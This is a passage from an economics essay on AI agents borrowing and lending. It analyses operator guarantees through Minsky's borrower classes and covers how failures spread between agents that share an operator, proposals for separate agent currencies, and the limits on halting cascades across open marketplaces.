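| Legal guarantee | the full 3,000 from the operator | 3,000, though perhaps late |
| Habit of rescue, with loans limited to each agent's account | nothing beyond those accounts | whatever the operator chooses to pay |
| Separate company funded with the 1,000 | the company's 1,000 | 1,000, unless a court makes the owners pay |

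Operators that usually rescue failing agents are likely to stop when lenders most need them to continue. Suppose each agent normally earns its operator 2 a week. Paying 50 to save it makes sense if it will keep earning for more than 25 weeks. If demand halves and earnings fall with it, the operator needs 50 weeks to recover its money, so the fall in demand that makes agents fail also makes them less worth saving. An operator that spent its reserve of 1,000 and then stopped would rescue a third of the 60 agents, and lenders that had expected it to rescue nine in ten would have charged far too little interest.

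The thinly funded company gives its owners a reason to take risks, because they keep the profits in good months and can lose no more than 1,000 in a bad one. This is a familiar problem with limited liability, and lenders usually respond by asking the owners for a guarantee.

When an operator guarantees its agents, they are effectively its accounts, and Minsky's classes apply to the operator. Suppose one operator owns the translation agent, the data agent and the computing reseller from the first example and moves money freely among them. The agents' combined income of 300 a week covers their combined interest of 166 but not the principal of 2,075. The operator is therefore a speculative borrower, although the reseller alone was a Ponzi borrower. The operator becomes a Ponzi borrower only if average weekly income per agent falls below about 55.

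The first four premises may then apply to operators too. The fifth is easier to satisfy for operators, because they are usually people or companies and can't escape a debt by wiping their own memory.

A quiet period could also lead an operator to reduce its margin of safety. If failures are independent, the operator with 200 agents and a reserve of 1,000 has a 58 per cent chance of going a year without more than 15 failures in any month. After such a year, 250 of the reserve may look idle. If the operator withdraws it, the chance of running out in a given month rises from about 1 in 860 to about 1 in 23.

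Missed payments can also spread between agents that have no dealings with each other but share an operator. Suppose the operator's other 140 agents hold 20 each, or 2,800 in total. The operator can take 2,000 from them to pay the failed agents' remaining debts, but this leaves the 140 with less than 6 each. An agent whose customers all pay on time may then miss its next bill because the operator took most of its balance.

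Lenders should therefore limit what they lend to an operator as a whole. A supplier that extends 50 of credit to each of ten agents with the same operator has 500 at risk on that operator. Reid and colleagues recommend exposure limits for dealings with unfamiliar agents, but a limit per agent would not cap the total lent to one operator's agents.

Existing financial institutions are also likely to favor lending to operators rather than to agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) predicts that banks, brokers and custodians will remain central in regulated finance, and suggests that a bank might let an agent prepare a payment instruction but not sign the transaction. Such a bank would be lending to the agent's operator. Minsky's account would then describe ordinary business debt that software manages, perhaps much faster. Agents that borrow without a known operator, or whose operator has not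 promised to cover their debts, would still have debts of their own.

### How losses reach the wider economy

If an operator pays the missing 2,000 from its other business, it protects the agents' creditors by moving the loss outside the market for agents. A small translation company, for example, might have to delay paying its human translators. If the operator does not pay, the lenders bear the loss, and some of them may be people with savings in a lending pool.

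In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade. The more this economy and the human economy affect each other, the more permeable it is. They worry about crashes like the one in 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. If a sandbox economy were unplanned and permeable enough, a crash among agents could spread to everyone else.

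One way to reduce this risk is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents may use only credits, and each operator can buy or sell at most 100 credits a day for dollars. A wave of defaults could wipe out debts among agents, but operators could not take much money out of the market in a day. People who had bought credits could still lose what they paid for them.

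The same limit that could contain a crisis would also slow a rescue, unless someone could suspend it in an emergency. The operator that was 2,000 short would need 20 days to bring in enough credits, and by then its agents' debts would be long overdue.

If agents used a separate currency, its issuer could be the lender of last resort that operators can't be. It could create 2,000 more credits and lend them to the failing agents. This would help with debts that agents owe one another, but not with bills in dollars. If the issuer had promised to exchange every credit for a dollar, the new credits would increase the amount it might have to pay out. If each credit stood for an hour of computing time, the issuer could create more credits without having any more computing time to back them.

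Isolation also has a more basic drawback, because agents often buy from ordinary companies that need ordinary money to pay their bills. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless. They favour partial barriers, with some human oversight of currency exchange, and suggest that several specialised currencies might stop trouble in one group of agents from spreading to others.

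Today's payments have almost none of this insulation because agents pay with USDC or company cards, so an agent's loss is somebody's loss in dollars from the start. But the monthly total Hodge estimated would be a minor sum for a single medium-sized company. Xiang and colleagues add that most of the x402 settlements recorded on Base over 280 days were fictitious or internal to one operator.

An outside shock can also reduce what an operator's reserve can pay for. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes dollar-linked tokens as a hidden dependency, because agents measure their budgets and losses in them and may hold them indirectly, for example through a lending pool. Suppose an operator's reserve is 1,000 of these tokens and their price falls to 95 cents. The reserve still covers debts of 1,000 tokens, but it falls $50 short of a $1,000 bill from a computing company. Every operator with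 the same token in reserve would have this problem, so their refills would shrink on the same day.

No operator can close the boundary alone. Tomašev and colleagues write that permeability depends on many people's choices, and they expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by default. An operator that kept its own agents in a closed market would lose access to outside suppliers and customers that its rivals could still trade with.

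Reid and colleagues show how an operator has fewer options as its agents deal with more outsiders. They distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments without a central authority. In a system it controls, the operator can stop an agent and reverse most of what happened. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, the operator needs that organisation's agreement, or a court, to undo it.

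In one example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit. An operator that decides to stop refilling its agents' accounts could face the same problem, because the agents may keep making promises that they expect it to fund.

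Shared systems can slow such mistakes with a clearance period, during which either side can intervene before a purchase becomes final. An hour-long period would give an operator time to add money or cancel a purchase, but the seller would have to wait that long for a firm sale. Shared systems can also delay transactions or pause trading when many agents act at once, much as stock exchanges do.

In open environments, a cascade may cross marketplaces and registries owned by different companies, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could stop it. No standards body has yet brought these companies together to agree on a joint halt. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered a halt would be legally protected against claims from businesses whose payments it interrupted.
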